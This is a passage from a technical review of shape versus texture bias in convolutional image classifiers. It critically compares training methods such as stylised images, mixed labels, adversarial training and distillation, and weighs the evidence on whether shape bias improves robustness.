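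We can estimate how much of the rise in shape bias comes from lost texture answers by changing one part of the score and holding the other fixed. If only texture match had fallen, shape bias would have risen from 19.5 to 33.4 per cent. If only shape match had risen, shape bias would have reached 44.2 per cent. By this estimate, lost texture answers account for roughly a third of the total rise and new shape answers for most of the rest.

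Colour distortion and blur together raised shape bias by 11 points and left accuracy slightly higher. The last three changes raised shape bias by another 26 points but lowered accuracy by 4.8 points. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found a similar trade-off between accuracy and shape bias in the networks of Geirhos and colleagues. Colour distortion, blur and noise gave almost the same shape bias as joint training on Stylized-ImageNet (36.1 and 36.6 per cent) but lowered accuracy less, by 0.7 points instead of 1.5.

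A related idea is to start training with blurred images and gradually sharpen them, as a baby's eyesight sharpens. As with fine-tuning Shape-ResNet on ordinary photographs, training would end with sharp images in which fur predicts "cat", so the preference for texture could return. Early blur could still have a lasting effect if it changed what the first layers learned, but researchers would need to measure the preference at the end of training, not just during the blurred stage.

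### Labels for both cues

Training can reward the network for using both shape and texture, rather than making texture useless. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, used style transfer to combine pairs of training photographs into images such as a chimpanzee with the surface of a lemon. The new texture belongs to a class that the network has to learn, whereas the textures in Stylized-ImageNet come from paintings.

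The label of such an image is a mixture,

$$\tilde y=\gamma y_s+(1-\gamma)y_t ,$$

where $y_s$ is the label of the photograph that supplied the shape and $y_t$ the label of the one that supplied the texture. With $\gamma=1$ the network learns to answer by shape, and with $\gamma=0$ by texture. Li and colleagues chose 0.8, so the correct answer for the example is 80 per cent chimpanzee and 20 per cent lemon.

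The mixed label keeps the gradient from shrinking to almost nothing once the network has learned to use one cue. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to a class's score is the predicted probability minus the target. Suppose the network gives "chimpanzee" a probability of 0.99 and "lemon" 0.01. With an ordinary chimpanzee label, both gradients are only 0.01 in size, so learning has almost stopped. With a mixed label that gives "lemon" a target of 0.2, the gradient for "lemon" is 0.01 − 0.2 = −0.19, so training keeps raising the lemon score, which the network can do only by using the texture.

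Li and colleagues also trained one network with labels based only on shape and another with labels based only on texture. The shape network recognised obelisks well but did badly on fur coats. The texture network recognised brain coral well but had trouble with trolleybuses, whose sides carry changing advertisements. The shape network labelled one photograph of a fur coat "poncho" and the texture network labelled it "Egyptian cat", while the network trained with mixed labels classified it correctly. These examples help explain why a strong preference for either cue can lower accuracy. For instance, a lemon is hard to tell from an orange without texture.

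Training with mixed labels raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.4 to 76.9 per cent and the deeper ResNet-152's from 78.6 to 79.8 per cent. Doubling the amount of ordinary training did not improve ResNet-50 and raised ResNet-152 to only 79.1 per cent. ResNet-50 reached 76.2 per cent when trained on the same images with shape-only labels, so the gain depends on the labels as well as the extra images.

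The method probably loses little accuracy on photographs because Li and colleagues trained on ordinary and mixed images together but normalised the activations of each kind separately, then used the normalisation settings for ordinary images in testing. This separation also makes it easier for the network to handle the mixed images as a separate task. Kim and colleagues measured a shape bias of 31.3 per cent for one ResNet-50 from this work, up from 22.2 per cent for the standard network. They list it as "Shape Bias Augmentation", so it is unclear whether it learned from mixed or shape-only labels.

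Researchers can also train several networks to rely on different cues without relabelling any images. For example, two classifiers might each compute a weighted sum of a fur cue and an outline cue, with weights $w_f,w_o$ and $v_f,v_o$. Adding the penalty $w_fv_f+w_ov_o$ to the loss discourages them from relying on the same cue. The penalty is large if both depend on fur and zero if one uses only fur and the other only outline. But both classifiers may fit the training images perfectly, so choosing between them still requires images in which fur and outline indicate different classes.

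### Adversarial training and a comparison of 32 networks

Adversarial training was not designed to change the preference between shape and texture, yet it can have a very large effect on the shape-bias score. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, an attack looks for the small change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and gradient descent then adjusts the weights $w$ to lower the loss on the altered image:

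$$\min_w\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_w(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ sets how much each pixel may change. If a faint coat pattern makes some pixels 2 brightness levels lighter and others 2 levels darker, an attack that can change each pixel by 4 levels can reverse the pattern completely. The same attack can only reduce a 100-level jump at the cat's outline to 92. Faint detail therefore becomes an unreliable cue during training, while strong contours remain useful.

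Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50s: one standard network, 12 with adversarial training, and 19 with other training methods. The table gives the range of scores in each group.

| Training | Networks | Shape bias on cue-conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Mixing or masking images | 8 | 19–22% | 0.74–0.85 | 0.60–0.74 |
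| Distorting texture | 5 | 27–36% | 0.63–0.80 | 0.52–0.60 |
| Shape augmentation | 3 | 23–37% | 0.68–0.73 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Contrastive learning | 3 | 16–31% | 0.59–0.67 | 0.43–0.53 |
| Adversarial training | 12 | 27–74% | 0.43–0.67 | 0.50–0.55 |

The shape-augmentation group consists of the two networks that used both Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet, and the one from Li and colleagues. SimCLR uses contrastive learning.

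Adversarial training produced by far the highest shape biases on the cue-conflict images, and stronger attacks generally gave higher scores. But the adversarially trained networks as a group showed no significant change in preference on REFINED-BIAS. The network with the highest cue-conflict score, 74 per cent, had a shape sensitivity of only 0.43 on REFINED-BIAS, compared with 0.56 for the standard network. Its texture sensitivity was 0.51, slightly higher than its shape sensitivity.

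These results suggest that the cue-conflict score rose without the network getting better at using shape. One possible reason is that style transfer encodes part of the texture in faint detail that adversarial training teaches the network to ignore, so the network classifies more images by shape. Kihara and colleagues found similar evidence in a separate test, where adversarial training lowered a ResNet-34's accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 73.9 to 66.0 per cent and also lowered its accuracy on sketches.

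By contrast, the eight networks trained with image mixing and masking had the highest average shape sensitivity of any group, but their cue-conflict scores were no higher than the standard network's, probably because they had also become better at using texture. The training recipes also differed in their optimisers and loss functions and ran for 100 to 800 passes through the training data, so mixing alone does not explain the gains.

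The ratio on REFINED-BIAS can mislead in the same way as the old one. The SimCLR network was only slightly more sensitive to shape than the standard network (0.59 against 0.56), but it was less sensitive to texture (0.43 against 0.57). Most of its apparent shift towards shape therefore comes from using texture less.

Kim and colleagues regard the comparison as evidence that REFINED-BIAS is the better test, because its results match their expectations that shape augmentation would increase the preference for shape and adversarial training would leave it unchanged. This argument is partly circular, since the test is meant to measure the effect of adversarial training. They also consider it a weakness of the cue-conflict test that its results showed no significant shift for shape augmentation. But the shape-augmentation group has only three networks, and one of them was fine-tuned on ImageNet,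 which would be expected to restore its texture preference.

Small differences in the table mean little. As the limit on one kind of attack rose from 0.05 to 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, shape sensitivity went from 0.67 to 0.51, 0.57 and 0.51. An effect of attack strength should be smoother, so two networks with nearly the same training may differ by 0.1 or more. The lasting gain of 0.12 in the fine-tuned Stylized-ImageNet network is about that size. Training each network several times from different random initial weights would show which gains are real.

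### Wider pooling and sparser activations

Some researchers change the network instead of the training images. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) took a trained ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50, and spread out the positions that its max pooling compares, so that the network would combine information from a wider region. With a dilation of 2, a 3 × 3 pooling window skips every other position and spans a 5 × 5 area. They retrained only the final classification layer, so the method takes very little computation.

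They tested it on six small datasets. To estimate how much each dataset depends on shape, they smoothed away fine detail while keeping strong edges, then measured how similar the smoothed images were to the originals. A similarity near 1 means the originals had little texture to remove.

| Dataset | Similarity after smoothing | Accuracy, standard pooling | Accuracy, dilated pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
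| Sketches | 0.999 | 54.5% | 53.6% |
| Silhouettes | 0.989 | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| Anime faces | 0.821 | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| Traffic signs | 0.810 | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| Textures | 0.709 | 46.6% | 42.9% |
| Dog breeds | 0.699 | 71.5% | 58.7% |

Sawada and colleagues recommend the method for datasets with a similarity above 0.8. Four of the six datasets qualify, and accuracy rose on two of these and fell on the other two. The large losses on textures and dogs show that the change interferes with fine detail, but they do not show that the network uses shape better. The researchers did not test the method on cue-conflict images.

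The proposed mechanism is also doubtful for this architecture. Like ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50 has a single max-pooling layer, near the start. Dilating it widens the theoretical receptive field of the last units by only four pixels, or about 1 per cent. A simpler explanation for the losses is that the frozen filters after the pooling layer receive feature maps unlike those they were trained on.

Another network from the same experiments was trained on ImageNet with wider spacing in its 3 × 3 convolutions. It improved accuracy on all four datasets above the threshold, by 1.1 to 4.3 points, but its accuracy on dog breeds was only 45.0 per cent. Training a network with wider filters therefore seems to work better than stretching one layer of a finished network, though it makes breeds much harder to tell apart.

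Another way to change what passes through a network is to make its activations sparse by keeping only the strongest. Many weak responses to a surface may then drop out, while a few strong responses to contours remain. The evidence is mixed, since Kayyam found less reliance on texture with gratings and dots but not with textured digits and clothing.

### Learning from an event camera

An event camera records changes in brightness, so edges leave a clearer trace in its data than uniform surfaces do. Kihara and colleagues used knowledge distillation to apply this property to a network that works with ordinary colour photographs. They trained the teacher network, a ResNet-34, on event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor. The student network, another ResNet-34, received the original photographs and learned partly from the correct labels and partly from the teacher's probabilities.

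The student minimised

$$L=(1-\alpha)L_{\text{CE}}+\alpha T^2L_{\text{KL}} ,$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Both networks divide their scores by $T=3$ before computing the probabilities for $L_{\text{KL}}$. Scores of 6 for "cat" and 3 for "fox" would normally give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, but after division they give 0.73 and 0.27. The student therefore learns which classes are hard to tell apart from their event recordings, in addition to the most likely class. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients that the division causes.

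With $\alpha=0.2$, shape bias rose from 21.2 to 37.5 per cent, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.9 to 69.7 per cent. The teacher classified only 48.4 per cent of the event recordings correctly. When the student learned from the teacher alone, it classified 53.5 per cent of photographs correctly, so the correct labels were important for limiting the loss of accuracy.

The student was more easily disrupted by shuffled pieces than the standard network. It was also more accurate on sketches, which suggests that it learned to use contours. As a control, Kihara and colleagues trained another teacher on edge drawings made from the photographs. That teacher's student improved on sketches by almost as much, but its shape bias reached only 27.0 per cent. Edges alone therefore seem to explain the gain on sketches better than the change on cue-conflict images.

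The method is also less attractive with better training. When Kihara and colleagues used a modern recipe with 300 passes through the training data, the ordinary network reached 75.9 per cent on ImageNet and the distilled one 70.8 per cent, a wider gap than before. The distilled network's advantage on sketches fell from 4.4 to 2.0 points.

### When another cue takes over

A network that relies less on one texture may turn to something other than global shape. In an earlier experiment, adding images with replaced textures removed a frequency shortcut for zebras, but a new one appeared for Siamese cats. Geirhos and colleagues also found that training on Stylized-ImageNet made their network more sensitive to blur. They suggest that the paintings used to stylize the images contain too much fine detail and that the network relied on sharp edges. Such a network could score well on cue-conflict images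 by using local contours instead of global shape.

A change in training can also make a network rely more on colour. Kihara and colleagues changed the hues of photographs and measured the accuracy of several ResNet-34s that differed only in their training. The standard network kept 84 per cent of its normal accuracy, and a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet together kept 86 per cent. The adversarially trained network kept only 77 per cent, which suggests it depended more on colour than the standard network did. The student of the event-camera teacher kept 94 per cent.

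That student lost a larger share of its accuracy than the standard network when heavy pixelation broke up the edges in an image. Kihara and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the student had come to depend on continuous contours.

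## Whether more reliance on shape improves generalisation

Much of the interest in raising shape bias came from the hope that it would help networks recognise images unlike their training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues argued that noise, rain and snow easily disrupt a texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable. A network that recognises a cat by its outline should therefore make fewer mistakes in these conditions than one that recognises it by its fur.

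### The original evidence

Geirhos and colleagues distorted photographs in several ways, such as adding random noise, lowering contrast and removing high or low frequencies. The ResNet-50 trained only on Stylized-ImageNet, which included none of these distortions, was more accurate than the standard network on all of them except blur, and came close to human accuracy.

They also reported results on ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, fog and JPEG compression. The score is a network's error rate divided by AlexNet's, so lower is better. Finally, they used each network as the basis of an object detector, which has to draw a box around each object and name it. Under the detection score, mAP50, a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least 50 per cent, and missed objects and false detections lower the score.

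The table adds the networks' shape-bias scores on cue-conflict images.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Corruption error | Detection, mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 22.2% | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 81% | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| Both together | 36.6% | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| Both together, then ImageNet | 22.9% | 73.8 | 75.1 |

Geirhos and colleagues expected a shape bias to help object detection because bounding boxes line up with objects' outlines. But the network with by far the strongest shape bias did no better than the standard network, and the best detector had almost the same shape bias as the standard one. The gains seem to come from training on both kinds of image rather than from a preference for shape.

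The corruption results are less clear, because the network trained only on stylised images is also much less accurate on undistorted photographs. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) reports that this network kept 66 per cent of its normal accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 54 per cent for the standard network.

### Separating shape from stylisation

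Stylised training images make texture unreliable, but they also show the network each class in a wide range of colours and brushstrokes. Either effect could make the network more robust. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these effects by training networks on edge maps, which are white contours on a black background. Edge maps preserve shape and remove texture without adding variety of style.

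The experiments used 20 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-18. Most networks trained first on altered images and then on a mixture of these and ordinary photographs. All reached about 87 per cent accuracy on undistorted photographs, so differences in their accuracy on corrupted images reflect robustness. The table gives their classifications of 100 cue-conflict images and the shape bias calculated from those classifications.

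| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

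Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered robustness. The most robust network, trained on blended images, gave fewer than half as many shape answers as the edge-map network. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes networks robust and that the higher shape bias is mostly a by-product. Styles taken from other photographs in the dataset worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

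Mummadi and colleagues also say that edge maps raise shape bias more than stylised photographs do, but this depends on the measure. The edge-map network gave more shape answers (46 against 34), while the stylised network had the higher ratio (94 per cent against 75) because it gave almost no texture answers. Their main conclusion holds either way, because the edge-map network was much more shape-biased than the ordinary one by both measures and no more robust.

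The result also held for ResNet-50. Its accuracy on corrupted images was 58.0 per cent with ordinary training, 52.2 per cent with edge maps and 78.2 per cent with stylised photographs. In a test with 200 classes, adding edge maps to stylised training produced more shape-based answers but lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 52.4 to 47.7 per cent.

However, edge maps look very different from photographs, and a network trained on them may come to depend on crisp lines, which noise and blur damage. The experiment shows that classifying more images by shape is not enough to make a network robust, though another way of learning shape might help.

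In another experiment, Mummadi and colleagues kept the ordinary network's convolutional filters fixed and retrained only two numbers for each feature map, a scale $\gamma$ and an offset $\beta$, which turn a normalised activation $F$ into $\gamma F+\beta$. Retraining on blurred images raised accuracy on such images from 43.0 to 77.3 per cent. Retraining on stylised images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The ordinary network must already have had filters that were useful for both tasks but given their outputs too little weight. The network had trained on the same kind of distortion, so this was not a fair test of robustness to unfamiliar images.

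### The same images with different labels

A more direct way to change a network's use of shape is to change only the labels of its training images. Li and colleagues did this with images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. Gavrikov and Keuper later tested the resulting ResNet-50s on other datasets.

| Labels of the combined images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Corrupted images | Sketches |
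|---|---|---|---|---|
| No combined images | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 24.1% |
| Texture | 20% | 75.3% | 41.8% | 24.3% |
| Shape | 28% | 76.2% | 47.6% | 27.9% |
| Mixture of both | 26% | 76.9% | 48.3% | 28.4% |

The combined images hardly improved robustness when they were labelled by texture, but when labelled by shape they raised accuracy by 6.5 points on corrupted images and 3.8 points on sketches compared with the standard network. This qualifies the explanation based on augmentation, because varied training images are not enough by themselves. The network also has to learn from the labels that an object's class stays the same when its surface changes.

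This is some of the best evidence in favour of shape, but it comes from only one network of each kind. The network trained on mixed labels was at least as robust as the one trained on shape labels, even though its training also rewarded the use of texture. Learning to tolerate changes in appearance may matter more than preferring shape over texture when the two conflict.

### Forty-eight versions of ResNet-50

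The networks with different labels were part of a larger comparison of 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Gavrikov and Keuper measured each network's shape bias and its accuracy on four groups of tests:

- ordinary ImageNet photographs, including a newer test set
- corrupted or unusually difficult photographs
- sketches, stylised images and other artistic renditions
- images altered by an adversarial attack

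They then calculated rank correlations, which measure whether networks with higher shape bias also tend to have higher accuracy. Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ordinary photographs. Among networks that were not adversarially trained, it had a moderate positive correlation with accuracy on sketches and artistic images, but no significant correlation in the other groups.

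The positive correlation may arise partly because the tests use similar images. The artistic group includes Stylized-ImageNet, whose images have the same painted look as the cue-conflict images, so a network that handles painted surfaces well will tend to score highly on both.

Individual networks show how little the shape-bias score can predict.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | Corrupted images | Sketches | Adversarial attack |
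|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% | 28.4% | 39.9% |
| Standard | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 24.1% | 18.4% |
| Noise | 51% | 67.2% | 44.4% | 20.0% | 48.3% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% | 32.6% | 40.4% |
| Adversarial, strong attack | 72% | 54.5% | 28.8% | 18.6% | 52.6% |
| Stylized-ImageNet only | 81% | 60.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 12.3% |

DeepAugment and AugMix are augmentation methods that distort photographs in many ways. The network trained with them had nearly the same shape bias as the one trained with noise, but it was 15 points more accurate on corrupted images and almost 13 points more accurate on sketches. The modern recipe produced a more texture-biased network than standard training, yet it raised accuracy on all four tests in the table.

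The adversarially trained networks followed a different pattern. As the attacks used in training became stronger, shape bias kept rising, but accuracy on sketches, artistic images and attacked images rose and then fell, peaking when shape bias was around 50 per cent. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that a balance of shape and texture may work best against attacks, but note that these networks were very similar to one another, so the correlation could be spurious.

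*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that adversarial training produces smooth filters that block pixel-level noise, and that the hidden units detect simple features without a strong bias towards either shape or texture. This supports a simpler explanation for these networks' high shape bias. The filters could raise the cue-conflict score by hiding fine texture, without making a network better at recognising shapes.

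Other kinds of training also produce uneven results. In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024), networks with a higher shape bias usually performed better under changes in style but worse under noise. In the original experiments, by contrast, training on Stylized-ImageNet improved performance on noisy images. Whether a higher shape bias helps with noise therefore seems to depend on how the training raises it.

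Gavrikov and Keuper also tested whether the use of particular spatial frequencies predicts generalisation. Networks that could classify some images from their high frequencies alone tended to be more accurate, except under adversarial attack, although people can barely recognise images filtered in this way. The benefit levelled off quickly, and the correlation may reflect frequency shortcuts that several test sets share. Still, the correlation is evidence against assuming that a network will generalise better if it uses the same cues as people.

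### Two correlations that point in opposite directions

Kim and colleagues found the same negative relationship between shape bias and ImageNet accuracy among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, but a positive relationship among different architectures trained in similar ways.

The modern training recipe raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 to 80.3 per cent but lowered its shape bias from 22.2 to 18.7 per cent. Going from ResNet-18 to the much deeper ResNet-152 raised both accuracy, from 69.8 to 78.3 per cent, and shape bias, from 23.7 to 29.4 per cent.

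Both results can be correct, although Kim and colleagues regard the contradiction between them as a fault of the cue-conflict test. Suppose extra depth adds 5 points to shape bias and 4 points to accuracy, while heavy noise in training adds 20 points to shape bias and lowers accuracy by 5 points. Shape bias would then correlate positively with accuracy across networks of different depths, but negatively across training methods. This would happen even if shape bias had no effect on accuracy, because depth and noise each change both.

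To test whether using shape improves accuracy, researchers have to change the cue a network uses while keeping the rest of its training as similar as possible. *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) did this with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, steering one network towards shape and another towards colour. The two networks reached similar accuracy on ordinary images but behaved very differently on negatives, which keep the shapes but reverse the brightness and colours.

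Kim and colleagues tested networks on REFINED-BIAS, which tests shape and texture in separate images, and found that a preference for shape was associated with higher ImageNet accuracy in both comparisons. When they measured sensitivity to each cue separately, they found that the more accurate networks were better at using both shape and texture, among ResNet-50s with different training and within two families of large transformers. They conclude that relying on both cues improves performance.

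This conclusion does not extend to their comparison of convolutional architectures, where the more accurate networks were better at using shape but worse at using texture. Shape sensitivity correlated strongly with receptive field size (0.94), so a larger receptive field could explain both the better use of shape and the higher accuracy.

A network's accuracy may also correlate with both sensitivities because a network that is bad at recognising photographs will probably be bad at recognising contours and patches of texture too. Kim and colleagues also measured accuracy on ImageNet, so their correlations do not establish that using both cues helps with unfamiliar images.

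### Do shape-biased networks make human-like errors?

Even if a network is as accurate as a person and has the same shape bias, it may still fail on different images. *Beyond accuracy* introduced a measure of this called error consistency. It starts with the share of images on which two observers are either both right or both wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$, and corrects it for the agreement expected by chance, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

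$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the observers' accuracies. Suppose a person classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and a network 80. If their errors are independent, we expect them to be both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of the images. The table gives three possible results.

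| Images both get wrong | Images both get right | Agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70% | −0.15 |
| 2 | 72 | 74% | 0 |
| 10 | 80 | 90% | 0.62 |

The accuracies are the same in every row, so they cannot show whether the network and the person get the same images wrong. Even when the network misclassifies every image that the person does, the score reaches only 0.62, because the network also misclassifies ten images that the person gets right.

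*Beyond accuracy* found that the errors of standard convolutional networks agreed with those of people only slightly more than chance would predict. Those networks mostly relied on texture, but results for unusual images give reasons to doubt that a human-like shape bias would close the gap. The adversarially trained network in the earlier table had a shape bias of 72 per cent but recognised fewer sketches than the standard network, whereas people recognise line drawings easily. The network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias even closer to the human score of 96 per cent, but blur disrupted it more than it did the standard network.

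These comparisons are indirect because they do not match a person's errors with a network's image by image. A better test would calculate error consistency between people and networks that have similar accuracy but different shape biases. This would separate the effect of relying on shape from the effect of making fewer mistakes.

### When texture is the right cue

Texture is sometimes a valid cue rather than a shortcut. It helps distinguish a lemon from an orange or one breed of dog from another, and it is often the main evidence in satellite images. A network that learns to ignore texture may lose information that would still be reliable on new images.

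Gavrikov and Keuper found some evidence that texture helps with difficult photographs. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural images that networks often misclassify, only strongly texture-biased networks improved much. The best, trained with the modern recipe, classified 16.7 per cent correctly. But the network with the strongest texture bias reached only 6.4 per cent, so texture bias alone was not enough. The modern recipe may also have helped by making networks more sensitive to both shape and texture. Kim and colleagues found that it raised ResNet-50's sensitivity to shape from 0.56 to 0.75 and to texture from 0.57 to 0.74.

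Discarding texture could be much more harmful in medicine. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that the case for shape bias in object recognition may not apply to the detection of melanoma, a skin cancer. Doctors examine the colours and patterns inside a mole as well as its border, so replacing or smoothing the mole's surface in training images could remove signs they need for a diagnosis.

It is unclear how much current networks use those signs. When Burgert and colleagues smoothed the texture in skin images, their network lost little accuracy, but their filter preserves high-contrast patterns. A network that makes little use of fine texture may also miss useful evidence. Before using a skin-cancer classifier trained to prefer shape, researchers would need to check whether that training makes it miss more melanomas.
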